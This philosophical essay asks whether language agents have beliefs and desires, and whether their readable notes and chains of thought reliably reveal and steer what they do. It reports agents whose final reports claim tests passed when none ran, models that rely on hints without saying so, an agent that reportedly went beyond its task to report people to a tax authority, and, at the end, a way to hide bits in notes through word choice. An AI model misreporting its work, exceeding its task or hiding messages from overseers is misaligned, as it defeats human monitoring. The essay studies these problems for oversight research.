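A sceptic could say instead that the scaffold put a sentence about a party into the prompt and the model produced text to match. That is true, but it is compatible with the first explanation. To predict from the prompt that Isabella will invite her customers, an observer still has to consider what someone who wanted a party would do. The sceptic has described how the goal affects her behaviour, much as a neuroscientist might for a person.

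Interpretationism risks including too much, since we can also interpret a thermometer as believing that the room is warm. Dennett therefore requires that ascribing beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a designed artefact. List points out that this account still makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. But wrong ascriptions lead to wrong predictions, which limits what observers can ascribe. For example, someone who decided that Isabella wanted to be left alone would wrongly predict nearly everything she did.

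Neither theory requires any particular internal structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that both may therefore attribute beliefs and desires to much simpler systems, such as a program that has learned by trial and error to reach a goal in a game. A reader who finds that result absurd will want a theory that does require a particular internal structure.

### Sentences as inner states

Representationalists hold that to believe or desire something is to have an inner representation of it with the right causal powers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give this view special weight because, by one estimate they quote, most philosophers of mind probably accept some form of it. They use three conditions from Jerry Fodor: beliefs and desires must be semantically evaluable (beliefs can be true or false, and desires satisfied or unsatisfied), they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of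 everyday psychology must be largely true of them.

The record "The refrigerator is empty" meets the first condition because it is true if the refrigerator is empty and false otherwise. It meets the second if its presence in the context makes the character more likely to go shopping. One everyday generalisation is that people who want something, and believe an action will get it, tend to perform that action. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think we can reason about the characters this way, and conclude that English is the characters' language of thought, the medium in which Fodor supposed thinking takes place.

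The third of these steps is the weakest. Four of the characters who missed Isabella's party had expressed interest in it but had made no plan to go. Fodor requires only that the generalisations be largely true, and people also miss parties. But the characters would still have to follow the generalisations much more often than they broke them, and nobody has measured how often they did.

Adams and Aizawa objected that the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have conventions for reading them, and the same objection can be raised against the first condition. The line about the 2009 format did get its meaning from human language, through the models' training text. But if everyone who reads English disappeared, the line would still lead the worker to write code around the format. On a theory that explains behaviour by what representations cause, this is a reason to treat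 the line as meaningful to the system.

Listing the sentences in a system's files is not enough to find out what it believes, because whether a stored sentence is a belief also depends on how the system uses it. Suppose the calendar system's notes contain "The 2009 format is obsolete" because the checker copied it from a user's complaint. If the models treat the sentence as a record of what the user wrote, the system believes at most that a user wrote it.

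Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever has a certain role in a larger system, but they disagree about which role matters. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam identified a creature's mental states with the states of the Turing machine that describes its cognition. A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose rules determine, for each state and input, what it does and which state it enters next. Putnam therefore distinguished beliefs by their relations to inputs, outputs and other states. On this view, a language agent might have beliefs.

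David Lewis started from the platitudes of everyday psychology. His method is to write them all down, replace each mental term with a variable, and look for states that make the resulting statement true. With a single platitude about food, it would look like this:

∃b ∃d (seeing an empty refrigerator tends to cause b, and b and d together tend to cause buying food)

The symbol ∃ means "there is a state". The belief that there is no food is whatever state *b* turns out to be, and the desire for food is whatever state *d* turns out to be. The full statement, called a Ramsey sentence, would contain many platitudes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents satisfy it almost directly, because their designers built the stored sentences to work as everyday psychology describes. But a system may not work as designed, so this argument also depends on what the sentences actually do.

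### Theories that may say no

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the answer may differ on some theories of belief and desire. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief consists partly in dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out to be false. If language agents are not conscious, they lack part of what belief involves, but they can still be borderline believers if their other dispositions are right. According to the hedonic theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system without consciousness would have no desires.

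They reply that neither belief nor desire seems to require conscious feeling. They can conceive of someone who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it. They also suggest that if we met an advanced alien species, we could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether their brains could produce consciousness. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would assume the aliens were conscious because they behaved so much like us. The example is more convincing if we have a specific reason to doubt that they are conscious.

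Psychofunctionalism may also rule out beliefs and desires in language agents. It defines these states by the roles that the scientific study of human cognition assigns them, and language agents work very differently from people. The philosopher Ned Block called the theory chauvinistic because it could exclude intelligent creatures whose minds work differently from ours.

The number of theories that support Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's view is weaker evidence than it appears. Dispositionalism, interpretationism and Lewis's functionalism all assume that a state's role in producing behaviour is enough to make it a belief or desire. If that assumption is wrong, all three are wrong. Someone who doubts it needs an example of a state that has the role but is not a desire.

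### Agents that may have no desires

Patrick Butlin offers such an example in his reply, *The agency in language agents*. He notes in the abstract on PhilPeople that it is not even obvious that language agents are agents, because they select their outputs by querying a language model. Such a model predicts what a person would write next, which looks very different from pursuing a goal.

*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides that compares the two papers, gives Butlin's criterion for agency. An entity is an agent if and only if it can produce outputs that may be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value, the value something has as a means to something else. A system is sensitive to instrumental value if information about its goals leads it to modify itself in ways that make it more likely to reach those goals over several steps.

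Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) compares reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, with supervised learning, in which it learns from examples with correct answers. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of those outputs. An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, whereas reinforcement learning can strengthen a chess program's tendency to sacrifice a pawn because the sacrifice leads to a win 20 moves later.

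The criterion excludes systems whose success is due entirely to what their designers knew. The calendar system in the earlier example of the failed upload would not meet it if a programmer had written a rule to use the backup server. The system could meet it if it recorded the failure, planned another route and became more likely to choose that route in future. One lucky change would not be enough, because Butlin requires a systematic capacity to learn.

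According to the slides, Butlin considers four kinds of system:

| System | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot without further tuning | Borderline, depending on how systematically it learns from its context |
| Chatbot tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback | Yes, although its training rewards single replies, not whole conversations |
| Smallville characters | Yes, because memory, reflection and explicit goals let them learn what works |
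| Reflexion, a language agent that evaluates its own attempts | Clearly yes |

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil set a higher standard for agency. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), they conclude that language models are not yet agents, though they think that combining Park and colleagues' design with modules from a system called Coscientist could be a way to build one. Butlin agrees with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that the Smallville characters are agents, so their dispute is about desire.

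Butlin accepts that language agents represent their goals explicitly. In that respect they come closer to having desires than most reinforcement-learning systems, whose goals are only implicit in their rewards. He denies that this is enough for desire, using an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any switched-off radio he saw. This character, known as Radioman, does not want to hear music or news and sees nothing good about a radio being on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce action, but it is isolated from everything else he cares about. Intuitively, it gives him no reason to turn on radios.

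On the simplest dispositionalist account, Radioman desires that radios be on, since he tends to act in ways that would bring this about if his beliefs were true. A defender of that account can accept that he has this desire and call it pointless. We would certainly use the desire to predict what he will do in an electrical shop. The disagreement is partly about whether a desire must give its owner a reason to act or need only explain the action.

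Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the same example in a footnote about wellbeing. They draw on Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that a language agent could be counted as genuinely attracted to an action only if it arrived at the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. That would exclude habits and a drug addict's cravings. It does not clearly exclude Radioman, who might reason that a radio needs a battery, search a drawer for one and put it in. The problem seems to be his basic goal, since his reasoning about means is ordinary.

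*AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* points out that many philosophers who tie welfare to desire count only genuine desires, and classify some compulsions as desires that are not genuine. If genuine desire required conscious experience but desire in general did not, a language agent could have desires whose satisfaction did not improve its welfare. The calendar system could then want to keep the 2009 format, in a sense that helps explain its behaviour, without being better off when it succeeded.

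### Butlin's two conditions for desire

Butlin adds two conditions that he thinks a stored goal must meet to be a desire. The first is that the agent uses the goal in practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. The process that selects actions must count as successful or not depending on how well those actions serve the agent's objectives.

This condition concerns the process's function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but its function is to pump, so only a failure to pump makes it a bad heart. Suppose a model writes the next action of a character who wants to pass an exam, and the character gives up and goes to bed. The model has failed if its function is to find actions that serve the character's goal, but it may have done its job perfectly if its function is to predict likely text, since students often give up.

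Developers first train language models to predict text, so it is an open question whether the models also acquire the function of choosing actions that serve a goal stated in the prompt. Success at tasks is not enough to show that they do, because a model that imitates a competent agent will often choose the same actions as one that reasons towards the goal. The case for practical reasoning is stronger if developers use reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing whole tasks, because giving up then counts as failure by the standard used to train it.

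Butlin's second condition is that the processes by which an agent acquires and changes its desires must tend to make those desires fit together. In people, the same reward signals shape many desires, and frustration pushes people to revise desires that conflict. Desires strengthen or fade with experience, and people endorse some of them on reflection and repress others. No such processes connect Radioman's urge to the rest of his life.

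The Smallville characters do not meet this condition. Park and colleagues wrote the characters' goals, and the scaffold regularly prompted the model to reflect on a character's memories but had no comparable process for revising the goals. Even if organising parties had left Isabella too little time for the café, she would never have decided to hold fewer for that reason.

Butlin's account of desire is demanding for people and animals as well as machines. His 2017 paper *Why Hunger is not a Desire* distinguishes desires from basic drives, such as the drive for food. The condition of coherent acquisition therefore has some support independent of any wish to exclude machines, though critics can still ask whether coherent acquisition is necessary for desire or merely typical of human desires.

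A stronger objection is that desire may depend on a system's history. Two calendar systems could have identical models, notes and code, even though the line about supporting the 2009 format came from months of complaints and revisions in one, and a maintainer typed the same notes yesterday in the other. The two systems are in the same state, as automata theory defines it, so no future test could tell them apart. Yet if desire requires a particular history, one may want to support the format while the other does not.

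Butlin's condition would avoid this result if it required that a system be able to revise its present goals coherently, regardless of how those goals arose. The two systems would then either both pass or both fail. The condition would also be easier to test, because an experimenter could study how a system revises its goals without reconstructing where they came from.

### Systems that revise their own goals and notes

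Composite systems of 2026 have more ways to revise what they store than the Smallville characters did. Anthropic's Managed Agents can edit and curate their own memory files, and Cursor's planner agents set tasks for other agents. According to the slides, near-term agents with richer ways of learning could satisfy Butlin's conditions. These features bring agents closer to doing so.

However, most of these revisions change only plans and subgoals. If a user asks for a web browser, planners may change which part to build first, but the project is still a web browser. Human plans often work this way too. An employee may redesign a project to satisfy a client without ever questioning the aim of satisfying the client. But the employee's other desires, such as getting home by six, can limit how much they do for the client, and a new job can replace that aim. A system with a single fixed top-level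 instruction has far fewer aims to integrate.

Editing notes also does not necessarily make them more coherent. Suppose the calendar system's notes contain two goals, "Release a new version every Friday" and "Never release with a known bug". The goals do not conflict until a serious bug stays open for three weeks. A system that met Butlin's second condition would then tend to revise the goals, for example by allowing a late release when a bug is serious. A system that failed it might keep both goals and follow whichever came later in the file.

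An experimenter could introduce 50 such conflicts, remove the records of failed releases from some copies of the system, and have people who did not know the purpose of the test judge the notes a month later. The altered copies are needed because a model might tidy up contradictory sentences simply for reading badly. If the intact system had reconciled, say, 40 of the conflicts and the altered copies only 5, then experience of failure would be helping to make the system's goals coherent.

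The coding agents that Saebo and colleagues studied show why written goals can remain isolated from an agent's other tendencies. GPT-5 mini drifted from a rule that favoured speed over security but showed no comparable drift from the opposite rule. Training had apparently given it a tendency to favour security, while the speed rule existed only in a file, and nothing in the experiment was designed to reconcile the two. An agent that could notice such a conflict and resolve it stably would be much closer to having desires in Butlin's sense.

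Current systems are therefore more likely to meet the first condition than the second. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks could give a component model the function of reasoning about means to ends. Revising goals coherently depends on the whole system, including whether anything brings conflicting goals into the same context. A developer could build a process for revising goals today, but letting a system rewrite the instructions that limit what it does would be risky.

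### Representations inside a single model

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine the activations inside a language model rather than the stored sentences considered so far as candidates for belief. They conclude fairly confidently that these activations represent the world, but find the evidence inconclusive on the separate question of whether the model's behaviour is organised enough for beliefs and desires.

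One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists contained only the names of squares, such as F5 and D6, and nobody gave the model the rules or a picture of the board. It still learned to produce mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are separate programs, to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

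A probe might recover the board position from a model's activations even if the model doesn't represent the board. The activations could contain just the list of moves, and the probe could have learned to work out the position from that list. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations so that a square appeared to have changed, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach.

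Goldstein and Levinstein use further experiments to argue that language models satisfy other theories of representation. Structural theories require the relations between representations to mirror those between the things they represent. After Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples linking names for shades of red to numerical colour codes, it could link names for shades of blue to the right codes. It must already have had some grasp of how the colours relate. For theories that require representations to arise through selection, as eyes did through evolution, Goldstein and Levinstein cite training, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make better predictions.

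The inner models are not always coherent. Vafa and colleagues tested several with measures based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result in automata theory about when two histories leave a machine in the same state. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, for example, a model that represents the game coherently should treat them alike from then on. Models that did well on older tests varied in coherence on these measures. Other researchers found that Othello-GPT relies partly on a collection of rules of thumb, in addition to its representation of the board.

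Goldstein and Levinstein think that representations must combine with stable dispositions to act before they amount to beliefs and desires, so even a perfect representation of a game board would not be enough. A language model by itself only produces text, which limits the actions available to it. More seriously, its outputs may vary too much for goals to be the best explanation of them. Critics point out that a model can agree with a premise in one conversation and with its opposite in another. Goldstein and Levinstein think models' behaviour in games suggests that models can form the complex plans that belief and desire require, but do not consider the data decisive.

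### Whether a memory store makes beliefs stable

A composite system can overcome the first limitation with tools, since a worker that edits files and runs programs does more than talk. A memory store is a natural way to address instability between conversations. Suppose an experimenter asks the worker model in 100 fresh calls whether the calendar program should support the 2009 format. Without the notes, 55 replies might favour support and 45 oppose it. If every context includes the line from the notes about the format, 98 might favour it. The system would then answer consistently even though the model's function had not changed.

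A memory store also helps answer an objection that Goldstein and Levinstein take from the philosopher Grace Helton. She holds that you have a belief only if you are obliged to revise it given strong evidence against it, and that you are obliged to do something only if you can. A model's weights do not change during use, so it might seem unable to revise beliefs and therefore unable to have any. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn from evidence in its context, as when a few worked examples improve its later answers. They concede that it does not carry this learning into other conversations, and compare this to human forgetting.

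They also note that Helton's argument could allow a model to have occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, but not dispositional ones, which a person keeps while thinking about something else. The dispositional representations would be in the weights, which do not respond to evidence after training. A memory store can provide lasting representations that do respond to evidence. If the checker detects that users have moved to a newer format and updates the notes, the correction remains after the call ends and affects the next day's work. On this argument, the calendar system has a better claim to lasting beliefs than any of its models alone.

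The memory store does not supply all the stability that belief requires, because responses still vary and retrieval is still unreliable, two problems that Perrier and Bennett emphasise. In Smallville, for example, Tom gave conflicting answers about the party, and no single belief could explain both.

Agreement between answers is also easier to achieve than agreement between answers and actions. The 98 calls might have favoured the format only because the models repeated the stored line. A test for belief would have to check whether the system also plans for users of the format, expects complaints when the format breaks, and stops protecting it when the evidence changes. A memory store can make this possible by keeping one sentence available to every call, but the models still have to use the sentence in each of these ways.

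Stable notes can also preserve errors. If the checker adds a false line, every model may act on the same mistake for months. This does not rule out the system having beliefs, since a person's stubborn false belief is still a belief, but a memory store that no evidence could change would fail Helton's test.

### Block's lookup-table machine

In 1981, Ned Block described a hypothetical machine that challenges every theory judging minds by behaviour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and returns the next line. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers', but it only looks up strings, so Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own.

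Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store more strings than there are atoms in the observable universe. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words. Even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ were sensible, 10¹⁰⁰ would remain, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, since a theory of what belief is should also be right about imaginary cases. Some interpretationists may reply that we have no reliable intuitions about a machine so far beyond anything we could encounter.

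A similar lookup table could copy the behavior of Isabella, a Smallville character. For every series of observations she might have over two days, it would store what her original scaffold and model would have done next, so it would invite the same people to the same party. The table below shows how the theories divide. Its middle column gives Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's answers, except in the last row.

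| Theory | Smallville character | Lookup table that copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism (only behaviour matters) | Has beliefs and desires | Has them too |
| Interpretationism | Has them | Has them, unless the theory adds an inner condition |
| Dispositionalism without consciousness | Has them | Depends on which inner dispositions it requires |
| Fodor's representationalism | Has them | Lacks them |
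| Lewis's functionalism | Has them | Probably lacks them |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | At least borderline | At most borderline, if it is not conscious |
| Psychofunctionalism | May lack them | Lacks them |
| Butlin's conditions | An agent, but probably without desires | Not even an agent |

Dispositionalists can require that a system be disposed to move from one mental state to another, as well as to act, and the table seems to have no such inner steps. But as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini observe, Stalnaker identifies the inner states by how they help to explain behaviour. The table may therefore still count as having beliefs and desires, since we could explain its behaviour with the same ones that explain Isabella's.

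Fodor's third condition excludes the lookup table more clearly, because the table's sentences can each cause an output but do not combine. If Isabella learns that the café is closed, that record can combine with her goal to produce a search for another room. In the table, the search is just the stored entry for that series of observations. Butlin's criterion also excludes the table, because its success comes entirely from whoever filled it in and it never learns what works. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's Reality Requirement excludes at least Block's original version, since each reply depends on what the programmers believed about that reply.

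The automata-theory definition of state doesn't distinguish the table from the original system, because it classifies histories by the future behaviour they lead to, and the table reproduces that behaviour exactly. The two systems differ in how they produce the behaviour. Any theory on which the table lacks beliefs must therefore require more for belief than having the right states in this sense.

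Real models can work partly like a lookup table, and researchers can sometimes observe the difference between memorising answers and calculating them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first the model memorised the training sums, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it did well on new sums too. It had learned to place the numbers on a circle and add them by moving around it, and it then discarded its memorised answers.

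Othello-GPT passed a similar test. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in one experiment Li and colleagues removed all games that began with a particular one from the training data. The model did just as well on those games as on the others. A table filled only with the training games would have had no entries for them. Block's machine would pass because its table is stipulated to be complete, but no real system has a complete table.

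The calendar system's notes could also resemble a lookup table. If they consisted of thousands of lines such as "When report 4,182 arrives, edit line 60", each line would affect only one occasion, and the system would have nothing much like a belief about its users. The line "Keep the 2009 format working; people depend on it" is different because the system can combine it with other information. Deleting it could change what the planner schedules, how the worker repairs a bug and what the checker rejects. To make the same change in a lookup table, an engineer would have to find and rewrite every entry that the format affected.

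## Whether the readable record is what steers the system

If the line "Keep the 2009 format working" governs what the calendar system does, anyone who reads English can learn part of the system's aim without examining its activations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini based a safety argument on this idea in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A language agent stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences, and its scaffold fixes what each sentence does by determining when the model receives it and for what purpose. They concluded that people can learn an agent's goals by reading its files, predict its behavior much as they predict one another's, and detect a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out.

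They contrasted these agents with systems that learn their goals from rewards. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys in a world with many chests and few keys. When the researchers moved it to a world with many keys and few chests, it turned out to collect keys for their own sake. A language agent with the written goal of opening chests would, they argued, collect only the keys it needed. Under one set of illustrative figures, language agents would reduce the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over human-level AI from about 10% to 0.05%. Under a more cautious set, they would reduce it to 1.9%.

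The argument depends on three premises, each of which can fail while the others hold:

1. The record is complete, so no important goal or belief is missing from it.
2. The words mean to the system what they mean to a human reader.
3. The models act on the words.

### What the record leaves out

The first premise depends on whether the files contain the system's reasons. The files don't have to describe everything that happens inside a model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model's workings are hard to interpret, and point out that human planning also relies on neurons that nobody can read.

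Training can give a model a tendency that appears in none of the system's notes. Suppose the calendar system's worker learned to program mostly from projects that use one popular date library. Whenever it edits code that handles dates, it replaces the project's own functions with calls to that library. After a year the whole program depends on the library, although the planner never set a task about it and someone who read the notes every morning would not have predicted it.

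Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered a more sinister case, in which the model secretly promotes goals it has developed itself. They replied that the model does not know its outputs are driving an agent. They also argued that because its weights stay fixed, it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it. The first reply is out of date, since current scaffolds routinely tell the model which tools it has and where its memory files are. The second is right about plans that depend on events, since something outside the weights has to carry information about those events from one call to the next. But the habit of using the date library needs no memory, because the same weights produce it in every call.

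Programming agents do have unwritten habits of this kind. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs in which agents built on four models tried to fix bugs in real software. The standard plan in the prompt had four phases: find the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. The researchers removed the plan in some runs and changed or repeated it in others. Without a plan, the agents fell back on workflows from their training and fixed fewer bugs. Those workflows overlapped with the standard plan to varying degrees.

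To measure how closely an agent followed the plan, the researchers combined three scores:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of planned phases that occur, POC is the share that first occur in the right order, and PPF falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. An agent that found the code, patched it and stopped would score 0.5 on PPC, 0.5 on POC and 1 on PPF, for an overall score of about 0.63. Even with the standard plan in its prompt, GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Adding sensible extra phases early in the plan could make the results worse, particularly when those phases did not fit the model's existing workflow. The agents' behaviour therefore came from both a written plan and a trained workflow, and only the plan was visible in the prompt.

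An agent's account of its past work also has gaps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares three records from 5,851 sessions of developers using coding agents: the agent's stated plan, the scaffold's log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. The reports referred to about 9% of the actions, but a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so most actions were bound to be missing.

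The errors are more worrying than the omissions. To measure them, the researchers compared the sequence of actions implied by each report with the plan and with the log. They calculated how much of the sequence appeared in the same order in each, then subtracted the log's figure from the plan's. Reports tended to match the log better when agents had followed their plans, but they resembled the plan more the further the agents had departed from it. According to one report, all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. If such a report is used as notes for a later session, that session starts from a description of work that was not done. The measure is coarse, because it sorts all actions into six types, and most of the sessions used a single scaffold.

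### Words that mean something else to the system

A forum reader answered Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay with a counterexample to the second premise. BabyAGI, an early language agent, works through a list of tasks stored in a file. A programmer could add a small function that saves the opposite of each task and turns it back into the original whenever the agent reads the list. If the task is to write a poem about existential risk, the file contains "Do not write a poem about existential risk", and the agent writes the poem. The agent behaves exactly as it did before the change, but anyone relying on the file would expect the opposite.

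The stored sentence still controls what the agent does. If an experimenter deleted "Do not" from the file, the function would reverse the remaining sentence and the agent would not write the poem. A file can therefore pass a causal test even though its words mislead human readers.

In reply, the two philosophers agreed that nobody can interpret an agent's files without knowing its architecture. They claimed only that every language agent has a translation function that gives the meaning of its stored text, and that this function can be recovered from the architecture. In the poem example, the function is negation, and a programmer could find it in the code within minutes.

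Reading the scaffold's code shows how stored text is translated into action when the scaffold does the translating, but much of the interpretation happens in the model. If *m* is the stored text, *T* is what the scaffold does to it and *f* is the model, the agent's behaviour depends on *f*(*T*(*m*)). A programmer can read *T* but not *f*. If someone had trained the worker to treat "keep" as "remove", the scaffold would look normal, and only tests of the worker's behaviour would reveal the reversal. The translation function also has to be reasonably simple and consistent across tasks, because an interpreter who could use a separate rule for each sentence could make any file fit any behaviour after the fact.

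*Scaffolded LLMs*, an early forum post that urged caution about readable agents, gives two less contrived examples of mismatch. It cites "glitch tokens", strings of text that caused strange or unpredictable responses in some GPT-3 models. It also relays a claim that a user asked AutoGPT, another early agent, only to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and that it then tried to report them to the British tax authority. The post is openly speculative and its examples involve old models, but the second problem is not specific to them, because an ordinary instruction can leave its limits unstated.

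Meaning can also drift when one model summarises what another wrote. The line about the 2009 format might change like this over three months:

| Week | Author | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checker | Keep the 2009 format working; people depend on it. |
| 5 | Planner | Users depend on the 2009 format. |
| 9 | Worker | 2009 format: legacy, still in use. |
| 13 | Planner | Legacy formats: 2009, 2011. |

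Each note fairly summarizes the one before, but the instruction disappears in week 5, and by week 13 nothing indicates that anyone uses the format. If the developer then installs a new worker that has learned to treat "legacy" as a label for code to remove, the note could lead it to delete the format that the original line protected. Even if an instruction had an independent 95% chance of surviving each summary, it would survive 20 of them only 36% of the time.

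An experimenter could measure the drift by giving the notes from week 1 and week 13 to copies of the same worker and comparing what they do. Giving the week 13 note to both the old worker and the new one would separate the effect of the changed wording from that of the changed worker.

### Whether agents act on their notes

Even accurate notes are useless for prediction if they don't affect what the models do. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that store both full records of past runs and short lessons drawn from them. The records include observations and actions, while a lesson might advise looking up an exact name when search results conflict. They deleted the stored text, scrambled it, or replaced it with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols.

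In one experiment, agents performing tasks on websites had only lessons to draw on. Removing the lessons lowered their success rate on all four groups of tasks, but corrupting them, or replacing them with irrelevant lessons or symbols, did little harm and sometimes helped. Full records had much more influence. In a group of agents performing simulated household tasks, replacing the example runs supplied in advance with irrelevant ones reduced success from 78.4% to 47.8%, whereas success was still 77.6% when the researchers replaced the lessons with symbols.

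An experimenter who had only deleted the lessons would have wrongly concluded that the agents were using what the lessons said. The unrelated line in the earlier test of the calendar system's notes guards against this mistake. But Zhao and colleagues mostly measured success, and an agent can succeed equally often while working in a different way. Many of the lessons were also vague, and a specific rule about the 2009 format would probably have more effect. Their results still suggest that when a scaffold condenses detailed records to save space, the shortened text may no longer guide the agent.

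### Whether written reasoning determines the answer

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It is the most detailed readable record of a single call, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly than they have tested notes files. *Project Ariadne* (2026) defines the basic experiment. Let *q* be the question, s₁ to sₙ the written steps and *a* the answer. The experimenter replaces step *k* with a contradictory step s′ₖ and lets the agent continue from there:

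a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s*ₖ₊₁, …, s*ₙ)

The asterisks mark the new steps and the new answer. If *a** differs from *a* more often than the model's ordinary randomness would explain, the replaced step influenced the answer.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They corrupted one step, for instance by changing a number or confidently asserting a wrong answer, and deleted everything after it. They then counted how often the model continued to a wrong answer.

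| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The written steps constrained the answer more when the questions were harder for the model. The mathematics questions were corrupted differently from the rest, so Jia and Mu also matched the two kinds of corruption. Corrupted wording misled the model in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, while corrupted numbers misled it in 64.5% of cases on hard arithmetic. The same pattern appeared in a Llama model, but it was weaker in a model trained to reason, which carried fewer errors through to its answers.

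Ignoring a planted error doesn't prove that a model's written reasoning is for show, since a careful reasoner would ignore the error too. But the results do show why monitoring the reasoning is difficult. On easy questions, the model can reach its answer without the written steps, so they may reveal little about how it got there. On hard questions, the answer depends on the steps, so any mistake or malicious instruction that gets into them can affect it.

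Editing the text may also exaggerate how much a step matters, because the model can reread the altered text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text editing with changing the activations directly. Their questions required a model to follow a chain of two to six facts about invented words and state each intermediate result. They ran the model again with one fact changed, copied the activations from the place where it stated the altered result, and inserted them at the same step of the original run, leaving the visible text unchanged. They counted a step as carrying the answer only if the final answer changed to the exact word the altered fact implied.

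In Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of the steps passed the activation test, compared with about 11% when the researchers inserted the activations at random positions. When they edited the text instead, 88.2% passed. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share that passed the activation test fell from 68.4% for chains of two facts to 29.7% for chains of six. Both models are small, and the task is artificial. The gap between the two tests matters less for notes than for reasoning within a call. When the checker leaves a note for the planner, no activations pass between them, so editing the text is the right intervention.

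A model's written reasoning can influence its decision without reliably showing when the model makes it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from a second decision that had ended in a different move. The model then gave the second decision's move a probability of 60% to 67%, and the first decision's move 13% to 17%.

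Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. Its preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions where the text explicitly announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically by 523 tokens. Several edits to the activations had little effect on the move, but the researchers do not conclude that those activations were irrelevant. The swaps that Gurnee and colleagues made in the J-space did change answers, so the effect of an edit depends heavily on which part of the activations an experimenter changes.

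*RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it takes a consistent position through to the answer and also influences that answer. Both conditions are needed because a consistent argument can have no effect on the answer, and a step can influence an answer that contradicts it. Reasoning that meets both conditions can still omit something else that affected the answer.

The oldest evidence is from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 could be swayed by a hint in the prompt and then justify the answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were not very concerned, because they expected language agents to receive unbiased prompts and could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. But an agent's context now contains web pages, users' requests and other models' notes, and any of these can include a hint. Jia and Mu cite a 2025 study in which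 models trained to reason relied on hints but acknowledged them less than 20% of the time. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

### What an incomplete record can still show

An incomplete record can still influence what a system does. If editing the line about the 2009 format changes the calendar system's behaviour, that line influences the system, even though no file mentions the worker's favourite date library. Similarly, doctors can learn that a drug lowers blood pressure without knowing everything else that affects blood pressure.

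The calendar system's design also supports a limited version of the first premise. Its scaffold discards every context, so anything the system has learned from its users must be in the notes, the code or whatever else the scaffold stores. A reader might still fail to recognise it. *Scaffolded LLMs* mentions that a system could compress its messages or hide information in them. For example, a planner that wrote either "people" or "users" in each of 30 notes could store 30 bits in what looks like a choice of style.

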